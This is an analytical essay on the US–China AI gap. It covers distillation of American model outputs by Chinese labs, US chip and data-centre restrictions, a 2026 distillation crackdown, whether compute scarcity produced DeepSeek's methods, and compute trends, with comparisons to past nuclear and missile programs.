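Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation for how labs with little compute keep up. DeepSeek distilled R1 by training smaller Qwen models on its outputs. R1 scored 71.5 percent on the same public science test, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8 percent. Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

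Epoch AI guesses from this and other patchy evidence that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. A distilled model may also do better on the usual tests than in general use. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation is one reason Kimi K3 did poorly at hacking. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings still has to train it by trial and error on a large scale.

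If Epoch AI is roughly right, distillation explains much of why the gap is small. Like Pakistan's use of stolen centrifuge designs, it saves the follower time by using the leader's work. But Pakistan needed the designs only once, while a Chinese lab must return to the newest American model every few months. American companies can therefore interrupt distillation by blocking suspicious users or keeping their best models private.

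In November 2026, a crackdown on distillation coincided with US restrictions on the overseas data centres that Chinese developers rent. The developers had long relied on both distillation and rented overseas computing, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, is late as a result, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

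Doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases would by itself add about three months to its average lag, because its newest model would on average be six months old instead of three. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the American lead to grow to nine months from between three and six. A nine-month lag would be well within the range since 2023. The restrictions on chips and on the outputs of American models arrived together, so it will be hard to tell how much each contributes to any slowdown.

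### Did scarcity produce the methods?

People often credit the chip controls with DeepSeek's inventions, much as they credit France's withdrawal with Pakistan's centrifuges, and there is some truth in this. Epoch AI argues that a shortage of compute pushes labs to try risky ideas that might save a great deal, while a company with an enormous training run has more to lose if an experiment fails. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) adds that most Chinese labs publish their models, which helps them innovate close to the frontier with little compute. By March 2026, other developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

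But most of DeepSeek's methods built on earlier work or would have been useful even without the controls. Google researchers had trained very large mixture-of-experts models by 2020, and others had already worked on 8-bit training. DualPipe looks more like a response to the controls, since it works around slow links by keeping chips computing while data is in transit. However, the American rules had slowed the links inside each server, while the slowest links in DeepSeek's cluster were those between servers, which ran at 400 gigabits a second, a common speed for unrestricted H100s too. DeepSeek also found that DualPipe helps even when there is little communication to hide.

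Inventing the methods did not take many chips either. A study by Barnett, cited by Scher, found that researchers had developed about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Controls on large purchases could hardly have prevented that work. Scarcity probably led Chinese developers to put more effort into efficient methods and adopt them sooner, but any company with a large computing bill has a reason to want the same savings.

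V3 is also weak evidence that a lab can manage with poor chips. DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals, but each was as good as an H100 except for its slower links to other chips.

### A fixed goal or a moving one

Better training methods help a follower most when it is trying to reach a fixed level of ability. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about four months after Opus 4.6 was released. US chip restrictions can apparently delay China's access to a particular dangerous ability by months, and the compute needed for that ability keeps falling afterward.

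Keeping up with the leaders takes more compute every year as well as better methods. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, its training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3's some 16 months earlier. If the leaders' compute doubled every six months, it grew more than sixfold over the same period. DeepSeek would then have fallen further behind in compute despite becoming much more efficient.

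Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said it may be widening. The leaders may also gain from using their best models to do AI research. A company with more chips can run more of these models, so its methods might improve faster than others could copy them, and the assumption that progress is shared would no longer hold.

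The nuclear and missile programs mostly had fixed goals. South Africa used about 55 kg of highly enriched uranium in each bomb, and that amount didn't rise when other countries built better enrichment plants. Iraq's lengthened Scuds only had to reach Tehran. A Chinese model that matches last year's best American model may likewise be good enough for a particular task, but it has to compete with this year's best model.
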